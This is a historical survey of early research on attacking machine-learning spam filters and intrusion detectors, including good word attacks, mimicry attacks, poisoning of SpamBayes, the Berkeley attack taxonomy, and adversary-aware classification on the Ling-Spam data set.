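# Early theoretical work on the security testing of machine learning systems, from 2004

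## Spam filters, intrusion detectors and the first attack studies

Security testing of a machine learning system means attacking it under controlled conditions to find out how it fails and how much effort an attacker needs to make it fail. Theoretical work on the subject dates mainly from 2004 onwards. It started with email spam filters and with intrusion detectors, which watch a computer or a network for signs of a break-in. Both already faced attackers every day. Over about five years, a small number of researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, described the attacker formally, computed the attacker's best move, counted the test messages an attacker needs, and measured how far corrupted training data can distort what a program learns.

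### How a learned filter works

Spam filters and intrusion detectors are classifiers, programs that assign an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate, intrusion or normal. Experts can write a classifier's rules by hand, but a learned classifier gets them from examples. Its designers first choose the features, the measurable properties of an input, which for email are mostly the words it contains. They then collect training data, past messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and a learning algorithm uses these to compute a number for each feature, called its weight. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages labelled by volunteer Hotmail users. They kept every feature that occurred at least ten times, which left just under 290,000.

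The simplest learned filters are linear classifiers, which add up the weights of the features in a message and label it spam if the sum exceeds a threshold. A false negative is a spam message that gets through, and a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so comparing two filters requires holding one rate fixed. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%. They attributed part of this high rate to the labels, since users mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, or disagree about what spam is.

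Naive Bayes, which Sahami and colleagues first applied to spam in 1998 and which Lowd and Meek still called the most popular spam filter seven years later, takes its weights from plain counting. Its score for a message is

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each term in the sum is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The total is the log odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely the message is to be spam than legitimate, given these words. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each class. Words in real languages are not independent, but the assumption reduces the calculation to addition.

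The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) computed it from the value that the filter's owner attaches to each outcome. If correct decisions count as 0, a spam message in the inbox as −1 and a lost legitimate message as −9, their formula gives a threshold of nine to one (about 2.2 as a natural logarithm). The filter should then block a message only if it is more than nine times as likely to be spam as legitimate mail.

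A small example with invented figures shows the arithmetic and the weakness. A filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, so the first term of the score is log 1, or zero. For simplicity, the filter counts only the words present in a message.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 200 | 10 | 20 | +3.0 |
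| free | 300 | 100 | 3 | +1.1 |
| meeting | 40 | 160 | 1/4 | −1.4 |
| thanks | 50 | 150 | 1/3 | −1.1 |

A message with the words "free pills" scores 4.1, above the threshold of 2.2, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting", which lowers the score to 2.7, still too high. Adding "thanks" as well lowers it to 1.6, and the message reaches the inbox, still advertising pills. Lowd and Meek called this a good word attack. It is a form of evasion attack, in which the attacker changes an input so that an already trained system misclassifies it.

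In a real filter a single word usually matters less. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median spam message the filter caught scored 1 above the threshold. The most negative weight in their naive Bayes filter was then −0.13, so a spammer would need eight words of that strength to get the median message through. They compared it with a maximum entropy filter, which also uses weights and a threshold but is trained to fit the boundary between the classes directly. That filter let through 31% less spam at the same rate of false positives, but its most negative weight was −0.63. The filter that was more accurate by the ordinary measure was therefore also easier to evade by adding words, and its error rates would not have revealed this.

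### Why the sender's reaction matters

Error rates are misleading here because most learning methods rely on the assumption that all messages, past and future, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call this stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They explain that if it holds, predicting well in future reduces to making few errors on the training set, a problem a computer can solve. The assumption has a second, usually unstated part: the source does not change in response to the classifier.

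The weight of "meeting" in the example depends on only 40 spam messages in 1,000 containing the word, but the filter gives spammers a reason to use it more often. Dalvi and colleagues report that naive Bayes did well against spam at first, then spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up guilty ones with stray punctuation, and when filter authors had dealt with those tricks, the spammers found others. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that most filter authors had believed Bayesian filters could handle these attacks for them, but that the work had since become a game of cat and mouse.

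Data also change without any opponent. People write about different things in December than in June, and by 2004 machine learning had methods for handling such change, known as concept drift. These methods let the source of the data change over time, but Dalvi and colleagues objected that they do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". Under ordinary drift, last month's mail is a fair guide to next month's, and a filter that follows the trend stays roughly accurate. But a spammer's next message depends on what the current filter lets through, so each correction to the filter changes the spam that follows, and last month's spam shows how spammers responded to the old filter.

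Retraining is still useful despite this objection. Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining to be the only effective remedy they knew against good word attacks, but they had to assume ("and hope!") that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The objection does undermine the usual way of evaluating a filter. Lowd and Meek's own test set was careful by ordinary standards. It consisted of 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004, later than the training data and addressed to different users. Such a set can show whether a filter works for new users and later dates, but it contains no messages from a spammer who has studied that filter.

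### The 2002 attacks on intrusion detectors

Computer security researchers had encountered the same difficulty two years before the first theory of attacks on spam filters. An anomaly detector is an intrusion detector that learns what activity is normal and raises an alarm when it detects anything else. Many anomaly detectors followed a design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues. Their detector records a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. During a period of normal activity, it stores every run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards, it counts the runs it has not stored. A break-in tends to produce many of these, since a mail program does not normally open a file, listen for network connections and start a copy of itself in quick succession.

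Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether an intruder who knows all this could do harm while producing only familiar runs. They put the question in terms of formal languages. Let A be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of all sequences that achieve what the intruder wants. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

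A ∩ M ≠ ∅

For a detector with a window of six calls, a finite-state machine that tracks the last five is enough to describe A. M is very large, because nearly any system call can serve as padding. The intruder issues the call with an invalid argument, so it fails and has no effect, and the detector, which ignores return values, logs it like any other. Once both sets are expressed as finite-state machines, a standard algorithm finds an overlap or proves that there is none. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the algorithm ran in less than a second.

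Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, the one detector of this kind whose source code they could get. They trained it for two days on the normal work of a file server, then chose a ready-made attack script more or less at random. The first search failed because three of the script's calls could not be reached from anything in the store of normal behaviour, so any sequence that used them, however padded, would contain unfamiliar runs. pH tolerates a few of these before it raises an alarm, but they wanted a sequence with none, so they edited the attack by hand. They dropped the three calls and changed the attack's aim from opening an interactive session on the server to creating a hidden administrator account, which would serve an intruder about as well. After a few hours they had a sequence with no unfamiliar runs. They checked it against the same store with a separate program, stide, but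 did not turn it into a working attack script. Their evidence therefore concerns only detection, and they assumed that the intruder had already gained control of the server program unnoticed.

In the same year, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, published a method for finding such a detector's blind spots and reshaping common attacks to fit them. Neither detector study involves word weights or a sum, but the attack has the same structure as the "free pills" example. The attacker keeps the purpose of the malicious input and varies everything else until the input falls on the accepted side of the learned boundary.

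### Two communities, 1993 to 2012

The oldest theoretical work in this area that Barreno and colleagues knew of is from 1993, when Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved limits on what a program can learn when an adversary picks some of the errors in its training data. It did not address spam filtering or intrusion detection. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming gave a talk at the MIT Spam Conference on how to beat an adaptive spam filter. That August Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington presented filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary at KDD, a data mining conference. At KDD in 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, which they called unrealistic, and studied how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to attack it. Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley presented a taxonomy of attacks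 on learning systems in March 2006. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), showed that an attacker could make SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

At the time, this work was closer to two lines of research than one, though it looks like one when set out by date. The people in one line often did not use the work of the other. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that to their knowledge nobody had developed a systematic approach to adaptive adversaries. That may well have been true for data mining, but Wagner and Soto had published a systematic approach for intrusion detectors in 2002. It is stranger that the Berkeley taxonomy omits both of the 2002 studies from its survey of related work, because it appeared at a security conference, uses an intrusion detector as its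 running example, and came from the same university as Wagner and Soto. The survey does cover Kearns and Li, Graham-Cumming, Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek.

The two sides did begin to meet. In 2007 NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. In *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues reported on a September 2012 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. By then they could speak of a "secure learning community", and they listed twenty-two invited talks.

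### Attacks as measurements

Security researchers contributed the habit of testing a system's strength by trying to break it. Wagner and Soto wrote their paper from the attacker's point of view and felt they had to justify this. They said they aimed to find the limits of current detectors so that others could build better ones, and pointed to cryptography, where it is accepted that codemakers must first be good codebreakers. Research on intrusion detection had so far lacked what they called "adversarial scholarship". Lowd and Meek made much the same case for spam filters. They argued that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness before it is in use, because spammers are unpredictable, but that one can simulate attacks on it, just as experts analyse the security of networks and cryptographic methods.

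These simulations ran on the researchers' own copies of the systems. Lowd and Meek attacked filters they had trained themselves, and Nelson and colleagues ran SpamBayes on a public collection of 92,189 emails. The studies measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, how many test messages it took to find those words, and what share of the training data an attack required. Barreno and colleagues hoped that such measurements would let designers compare learning algorithms by their security, as they already did by their accuracy. In the journal *Machine Learning* in 2010, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues went further and called it "incumbent on us" to investigate how learning performs under adversarial conditions.

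Mason (2008), in a message titled *interesting paper*, sent the abstract of the Berkeley study to the SpamBayes mailing list and suggested that it might be worth adding one of the study's defences, which keeps out of the training set any message that would do the filter much harm. Van Gasse (2008) replied eight days later that he thought he was already doing something similar by hand.

A successful simulated attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that if testers rate an algorithm by its performance against one type of attack, adversaries will turn to types that the test left out. Wagner and Soto's first search, for example, showed that every padded version of the original script would produce at least one unfamiliar run. But they had assumed an intruder who insisted on an interactive session, and a slightly more flexible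 intruder could avoid unfamiliar runs altogether.

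## Describing the attacker before testing

Every simulated attack, including Wagner and Soto's, assumes a particular attacker, so a tester has to write down what that attacker wants, knows and can do. Security engineers call this description a threat model.

In March 2006, Barreno and colleagues presented a taxonomy meant to cover attacks on learning systems in general. It classifies an attack by its influence, its specificity and the security violation it causes. They used "attack" only for actions against the learner and called a break-in to the protected computer an "intrusion", a distinction that other writers often dropped.

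### The three axes

Influence describes whether the attacker affects the training data. A causative attack, now usually called poisoning, changes what the system learns by influencing the data it trains on. An exploratory attack targets the trained classifier without affecting training, for example by sending it test inputs or analysing it offline. In his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) regarded causative attacks as the more fundamental kind for this field. Many kinds of systems handle cleverly modified inputs badly, but causative attacks are possible only against systems that learn.

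Specificity in the taxonomy is a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attacker cares about one particular input or a small set, such as a single advertisement. An indiscriminate attacker will accept anything in a broad class, such as "any false negative". A spammer with five acceptable versions of an advertisement is somewhere in the middle.

The security violation is the kind of failure the attack causes. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted, so it produces false negatives. An availability attack produces so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. A month earlier, Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) had made a similar distinction for spam filters, between attacks that get spam delivered and attacks that cause false positives.

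### Eight attacks on a spam filter

Two options on each axis give eight classes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) illustrated them with a spam filter in *The security of machine learning*, and the examples below follow theirs. Nelson and colleagues had carried out the two causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, and the measurements given for those attacks are theirs. The other measurements follow from the definitions.

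| Class | What the attacker does | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity, targeted | Sends harmless messages built from the words of one planned advertisement | Whether that advertisement gets through after retraining, and how many planted messages this takes |
| Causative, integrity, indiscriminate | Does the same when any of many versions of the advertisement will do | How many planted messages it takes before some version gets through |
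| Causative, availability, targeted | Sends spam containing the likely words of one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid | How often the filter misclassifies the target, for a given share of its words guessed and of the training data controlled |
| Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Sends spam containing a whole dictionary | The share of legitimate mail misclassified, for a given share of the training data |
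| Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Rewrites one chosen advertisement until the filter accepts it | The number of changes and test messages needed |
| Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Modifies many different advertisements and sends whichever passes | The number of attempts before one passes |
| Exploratory, availability, targeted | Sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim | The volume of spam needed to make that inbox unusable |
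| Exploratory, availability, indiscriminate | Does the same to any of several people in an organisation | The number of inboxes made unusable by a given volume |

For a causative integrity attack to work, the filter has to learn from the attacker's messages as legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues imagined a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a decoy, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The decoy reads like advice, but a filter that registers only which words occur cannot distinguish it from the spam. The filter must retrain on the decoy before the campaign begins, and the method works less well for words such as "Viagra" that the filter already associates strongly with spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009), in *Misleading learners*, demonstrated a poisoning attack on SpamBayes that caused spam to arrive in the victim's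 inbox.

The word "indiscriminate" has been used in two senses, and a tester has to choose one before measuring an attack's success. In the 2006 version, the indiscriminate integrity attacker wants to get at least one intrusion permitted, while in the 2010 version an indiscriminate attack makes the classifier fail on a broad class of inputs. An attacker who finds one working message among a thousand has succeeded by the 2006 description but achieved very little by the 2010 one. Barreno's dissertation separates the short-term goal of a single false negative from the long-term goal of finding false negatives consistently.

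The table also served as a checklist. When the Berkeley researchers placed earlier studies in it, the attacks on spam filters and the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors were all exploratory integrity attacks. Barreno writes that he and his colleagues used the taxonomy to find neglected types of attack, and they therefore chose causative availability attacks for their SpamBayes study.

### Moves and costs

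The 2010 article added a formal description of the interaction as a game between a defender and an attacker. The game for an exploratory attack proceeds as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure Aₑ for producing the inputs that the classifier will have to judge.
3. Nature supplies a training set X from a distribution Pₜ, and the algorithm produces a classifier, f = H(X).
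4. The attacker's procedure takes in whatever the attacker can find out about X and f, and produces a new distribution, Pₑ = Aₑ(X, f). The test set E comes from Pₑ.
5. Both sides add up the cost over the test set:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), for all (x, y) in E

Here x is a message, y is its true label and f(x) is the label the filter gave it. The function C assigns a cost to each combination of the three. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure Aₜ, which determines the training distribution Pₜ, and the rest of the game stays the same. An ordinary accuracy test is the special case in which Pₑ equals Pₜ, which is the stationarity assumption.

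In this game, the taxonomy's influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, and its specificity and security violation axes determine the shape of C. Suppose a filter blocks 30 of 1,000 legitimate messages and lets through 100 of 1,000 spam messages. These same decisions give different totals under different definitions of C. The total is 30 if C is 1 for every legitimate message blocked and 0 otherwise, and 100 if C is 1 for every spam message delivered and 0 otherwise. For an attacker who wants to suppress one competitor's bid, C is 0 for every message except that one, so the total is either 0 or 1.

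For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker gains exactly as much as the defender loses. The dissertation acknowledges that real gains and losses are rarely so symmetrical. In the group's own example of a spammer who disguises an advertisement, the disguised message annoys the recipient as much as before but may bring the spammer fewer sales.

### What the attacker can change

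*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), by an overlapping group of authors, described the attacker's capabilities in more detail and proposed two models of how an attacker corrupts data. In the insertion model, the attacker has unlimited control over a small number of data points. This suits a spammer, who can write any message but can get only a limited number into the training set. The tester measures the attack by the number of messages it requires. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all data points, but each only to a limited degree, and the tester measures the size of the change.

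Their example of alteration was a detector for unusual traffic on Abilene, an American backbone network. Each data point described one period of time and had 54 features, the volumes of traffic on 54 links. An attacker can send additional traffic, up to the physical capacity of the links, but cannot insert an extra period of time into the data.

The features also affect which attacks make sense. In SpamBayes a word is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change any single feature much, but one email can contain thousands of words. That favours a dictionary attack, which affects many words at once. The network data has few features, but the attacker can change any one of them a great deal.

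The setting also limits what an attacker can do. An outsider can usually create only malicious data, while an insider might also tamper with the benign examples. Huang and colleagues thought people filtering their own mail were unlikely to mislabel it on purpose and would be hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. Getting them to mark a garbled, spam-like message as spam seemed much easier. They therefore judged poisoning attacks that depend on spam mislabelled as legitimate mail to be unrealistic for SpamBayes, and concentrated on availability attacks. In a footnote they added that web-based mail changes the situation dramatically, because many of its users may be malicious and may mislabel messages deliberately. The same filter therefore needs a different threat model when it moves from a personal computer to a web service.

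### What the attacker knows

The 2010 article listed the attacker's knowledge under capabilities. Huang and colleagues treated it separately and divided it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. Separating knowledge from capability is useful because they can vary independently. An eavesdropper may see all the traffic on a network without being able to change it, and a spammer can send a filter any number of messages while knowing nothing about its weights.

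The Berkeley papers all assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues called this standard security practice. Huang and colleagues traced it to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The assumption was true for SpamBayes, since anyone could download its source code.

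According to the 2006 paper, an attacker who does not know what type of boundary separates accepted from rejected inputs might need a number of test inputs proportional to the size of the whole input space. An attacker who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen ones. A tester who wrongly assumed the algorithm was secret could therefore vastly overestimate the attacker's work.

That leaves the training data, the features and the current state of the classifier, such as its weights, as possible secrets. The researchers were cautious about all of them:

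- **Training data.** Attackers usually know something about the problem already, and a spammer has written part of the data. Barreno and colleagues found it "unclear how much is gained" by trying to keep the training set secret.
- **Features.** Secrecy may be realistic for a system with few deployments. But many features, such as the presence of single words, are so common that an attacker can guess them, and Huang and colleagues warned that simple features may approximate specially selected ones.
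- **Current state.** If many organisations use one centrally trained classifier, an attacker can get access to it and check in advance which inputs every other copy will accept. A classifier trained separately at each site is harder to copy but has less data to learn from.

Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantees from using a secret random element, such as a random starting point for training. They pointed out that many starting points may lead to the same classifier.

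How much knowledge a test should grant the attacker is a matter of judgement, and the papers differ. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues preferred to err on the side of overestimating the attacker. In the one attack they analysed mathematically in 2006, the attacker knew the algorithm, the features and the current state, and supplied every new data point. Huang and colleagues warned that it may be too pessimistic to assume an omnipotent attacker, who can reconstruct the classifier exactly.

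Their traffic study tested several attackers instead of choosing one. An uninformed attacker added traffic at random. A locally informed attacker could see the current volume on the one link where the traffic entered the network. A globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including all future traffic. Nobody can know that much, but this case shows the most that this method of poisoning can achieve. The locally informed attacker increased average traffic on the links by 10%, which raised the chance that a later attack would go undetected from 3.67% to 28%. Results for several levels of knowledge are more informative than a single figure, because a reader who disagrees with one assumption can look at the results for another.

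### Privacy as a third violation

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues wrote that the decision boundary may be sensitive, since someone who knows it may be able to infer confidential information about the training set. Their definition of an attack includes making a learner report information about its internal state, but their table has no place for this because every attack in it ends in a misclassification. In 2010 they returned to the point with the example of a spam filter, whose treatment of certain keywords may reveal the contents or senders of the mail it handles.

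Huang and colleagues closed this gap by adding privacy to integrity and availability. A privacy attack can be exploratory, if the attacker only questions the finished system, or causative, if the attacker also plants training data that make it reveal more about the rest. As a measure they adopted differential privacy, a definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. It applies to a randomised mechanism M that publishes some result computed from a database, such as a set of filter weights with noise added. M achieves ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one row and for every possible result t,

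log [Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, for instance, changing one email in the training set can make any set of published weights at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer can hardly tell from the weights what that email contained. According to Huang and colleagues, this holds even against an attacker who knows or controls every other row and has unlimited computing power, provided the attacker sees few results relative to the size of the database. Adding more noise increases privacy but makes the classifier less accurate.

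Differential privacy differs in kind from the other measurements in the taxonomy because it gives an upper limit for all attacks of a certain type. The dictionary attack, for example, shows only that one attack succeeds.

### Attacks that fit badly

The term "availability" causes the most confusion. In ordinary computer security, a service is unavailable when legitimate users cannot reach it, typically because an attacker has crashed or flooded it. In the 2006 taxonomy, the filter can be running perfectly and still count as unavailable if its answers have become useless. The definition includes false negatives, so a flood of accepted spam could count as a violation of both integrity and availability. The 2010 article narrowed the term to denial of service, "usually via false positives", but Huang and colleagues returned to the broader wording a year later. Anyone comparing results from these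 papers has to check which errors the term covers in each one.

Classifying an attack by the attacker's motive can also give a different result from classifying it by the errors it causes. Barreno described two reasons for poisoning SpamBayes until it blocks legitimate mail. One attacker wants a competitor's message to disappear. Another wants people to see advertisements, and expects that a user who keeps losing real mail will switch the filter off. The second attacker has the usual aim of an integrity attack but uses an availability attack to achieve it. A tester who looked only for accepted spam would miss this attack, because the poisoned filter blocks spam very well.

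Exploratory availability is the weakest part of the scheme. The 2006 table had a single entry for it, covering both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that such attacks on the learning component are uncommon, and suspected that someone who wants to deny service without touching the training data has easier ways to do it. Their example, a flood of replies to forged spam, does not require the filter to make a mistake, since bounces and angry replies are not spam. They also suggested that an attacker could send many emails with images so that slow image analysis delays the mail, which could happen even if the filter classified every email correctly.

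Retraining makes it harder to distinguish exploratory attacks from causative ones. A spammer who pads an advertisement with ordinary words tries to get past the current filter. If the recipient marks the message as spam and the filter trains on it, the filter treats those words as slightly more suspicious and becomes more likely to block legitimate mail containing them, whether or not the spammer intended this. Virus Bulletin describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell.

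### How the threat model decides the result

The SpamBayes experiments that Barreno and colleagues reported in 2010 show how much a result can depend on assumptions about the attacker. In one series, the attacker wanted to suppress a particular legitimate message and controlled 1% of a training set of about 1,000 emails. When the attacker guessed 10% of the words in the target message, the filter still classified 78% of the targets as legitimate. That fell to 5.8% when the attacker guessed half of the words, and to zero when the attacker guessed all of them. A tester who had assumed a poorly informed attacker could have called the same filter fairly robust.

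The definition of success matters as much. SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", for messages it cannot decide on. When the attacker guessed half of the words, SpamBayes labelled 23% of the target messages spam and 71% unsure. Barreno notes that some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. The attack's success rate was therefore 94% if users never look in that folder, but 23% if unsure messages stay in the inbox.

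The same experiments included a defence that rejects training messages which reduce the filter's accuracy. It caught every message of the dictionary attacks, so it would have looked like a complete solution if it had been tested only on those. Against the attack on a single message, it removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the words. When the attacker had guessed all of them, it removed 25%, and just 21% of the target messages were classified as legitimate. The researchers thought this was probably because the decision to reject a training message is based on its effect on a sample of known mail, while the targeted attack damages one future message that may not resemble anything in the sample.

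## Finding the cheapest disguise when the attacker knows the filter

After describing an attacker, a tester works out the best attack that attacker could make. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues did this for a spammer who knows everything about a naive Bayes filter, including the weight of every word. They then computed the filter's best response and tested both on real email.

### Two players and their costs

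The game is between a classifier, here a spam filter, and an adversary, here a spammer. Before the filter labels new messages, the spammer can change any spam message x into another message x′ = A(x), but cannot change legitimate mail.

Both players assign a utility, or value, to each outcome. The filter's owner also pays for each feature the filter measures. This cost is negligible for email, but in counter-terrorism, another application the researchers had in mind, measuring a feature can take many staff and expensive equipment. The spammer gains when spam gets through but bears a cost W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes made to disguise the message. These costs include whatever the spammer loses by changing the message, such as sales lost to a less persuasive advertisement.

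If the filter already accepts a message, the spammer leaves it alone. If the filter blocks it, the spammer finds the cheapest change that would get it through, and makes that change only if it costs less than the spammer gains from having the message delivered instead of blocked.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues stated, without proof for lack of space, that an equilibrium always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. A computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages, but that number doubles with every word the filter looks for, and the calculation needs the exact probability of each message. The general game is much harder to solve, because even with only ten words there are 1,024 possible messages, and the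 number of ways to label each one spam or legitimate has 309 digits.

They also objected in principle to equilibrium strategies, which assume that the opponent plays optimally. They called this assumption "highly unrealistic" in this setting, and standard game theory gives no guidance when it fails. They therefore studied a fixed sequence of moves. The filter's owner first trains it as if there were no attacker, the spammer then computes the best attack on that filter, and the owner computes the best reply to that attack.

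### The cheapest successful change

The gap is the amount by which a blocked message's log odds exceed the filter's threshold, and each possible change to the message reduces the log odds by a known amount. The spammer's problem is then:

minimise the total cost of the changes made

subject to: the total reduction in log odds ≥ gap(x)

A feature can take only one new value at a time. Dalvi and colleagues called the solution the minimum cost camouflage.

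Suppose the gap is 2.0 and the spammer can add three words, which reduce the log odds by 1.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and cost one unit each. The two most effective words reduce the log odds by only 1.9, so the spammer needs all three, at a cost of 3. If a delivered message is worth 20 more than a blocked one, the spammer adds the words. If it is worth only 2 more, the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

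When all words cost the same, the spammer can add them from strongest to weakest until the message gets through. Unequal costs make the best choice harder to find. Suppose a word's cost is its length, the gap is again 2.0, and the available words are an eight-letter word that reduces the log odds by 1.2 and two seven-letter words that reduce them by 1.0 each. The longer word gives the largest reduction per letter, but a spammer who starts with it also needs one of the others, for a total of 15 letters. The two shorter words are enough by themselves and total 14. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. The proof uses the knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of choosing items of different weights and values for a bag of limited capacity.

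Dalvi and colleagues got round this by rounding the log odds to whole units, which makes dynamic programming possible. The algorithm solves small versions of the problem, stores the answers and builds larger ones from them. For features with one alternative value each, the cheapest way to achieve a reduction of w units using only the first i features is the smaller of two numbers:

- cheapest(i − 1, w), if the spammer leaves feature i alone
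- cost(i) + cheapest(i − 1, w − reduction(i)), if the spammer changes it

In the three-word example, with units of 0.1, the gap is 20 and the words can reduce it by 12, 7 and 5. The first two words together reduce it by only 19, so the last word is needed. That leaves a gap of 15, which takes both of the other words to close, so the minimum total is 3.

The running time grows with the number of units in the gap, so finer rounding takes longer, but coarse rounding can give a wrong answer. With units of 0.2, the gap becomes 10 units and the two stronger words round to 6 and 4, which appears to be enough although they fall short by 0.1. The spammer can make such errors as small as necessary by choosing smaller units. The algorithm can also skip messages whose gap is too large to be worth closing. If no word reduces the log odds by more than 1.2 per unit of cost and delivery is worth 20, it can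 skip any message with a gap above 24.

### Working backwards from the message received

The improved filter, which Dalvi and colleagues called adversary-aware, relies on knowing the spammer's rule. It keeps most of the naive Bayes calculation and replaces one quantity, the probability that a spam message looks like x′ when it arrives. This becomes the combined probability of all the original messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

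P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), for all x with A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because the ordinary filter accepts it or because disguising it would cost too much.

The invented filter from the beginning of this history blocked "free pills" but accepted the message once the spammer added "meeting" and "thanks". If each added word costs 1 and delivery is worth 20, four different original messages reach the recipient as the same four-word message. The frequencies below follow from the word counts in the earlier example.

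| Words in the original spam | Words the spammer adds | Number per 100,000 spam messages |
|---|---|---|
| free, pills | meeting, thanks | 5,472 |
| free, pills, thanks | meeting | 288 |
| free, pills, meeting | thanks | 228 |
| free, pills, meeting, thanks | none | 12 |

Of every 100,000 legitimate messages, 2.4 contain all four words. The ordinary filter compares this with the 12 spam messages that contained them from the start and gets a ratio of 5 to 1, below the 9 to 1 needed to block the message. The adversary-aware filter compares it with all 6,000 spam messages that now contain them and gets a ratio of 2,500 to 1, so it blocks the message.

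With thousands of words, nobody could check every possible original. Dalvi and colleagues proved two facts that shorten the search. Every change in a cheapest disguise is necessary, so undoing any one of them produces a message that the ordinary filter blocks. A half-disguised message has the same cheapest disguise as the original if changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time and add up the probabilities of the resulting messages. This gives a lower bound because it leaves out originals that needed several changes, but the bound worked well in their experiments. In the example, it counts 528 of the 6,000 messages, and the ratio is still 220.

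The same formula can also make the adversary-aware filter accept undisguised spam. A spammer who follows the rule never sends a bare "free pills" message, because it is easy to disguise and the ordinary filter would block the original. The formula therefore gives such spam a probability of zero, and the new filter accepts any message with just those two words. This lets through a pharmacist's honest offer, and Dalvi and colleagues did point out that the attacker's changes can help a filter block fewer legitimate messages. But it also lets through spam from anyone who does not bother with a disguise, and their published results do not include a test of the new filter on unaltered spam.

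### The experiment on Ling-Spam

Their main results come from Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They divided it into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other nine. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and could attack in three ways:

- **Added words.** Each new word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20.
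- **Added length.** Each new character cost 0.1, which allowed 200 characters.
- **Synonyms.** The spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, at a cost of 1 each.

The filter's owner gained 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each spam message delivered. The loss for each legitimate message blocked was 10, 100 or 1,000. By the paper's formula, the filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam are above 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to one, respectively. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

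| Attack | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words | Ordinary | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words | Adversary-aware | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added length | Ordinary | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added length | Adversary-aware | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 | 196 | 229 |

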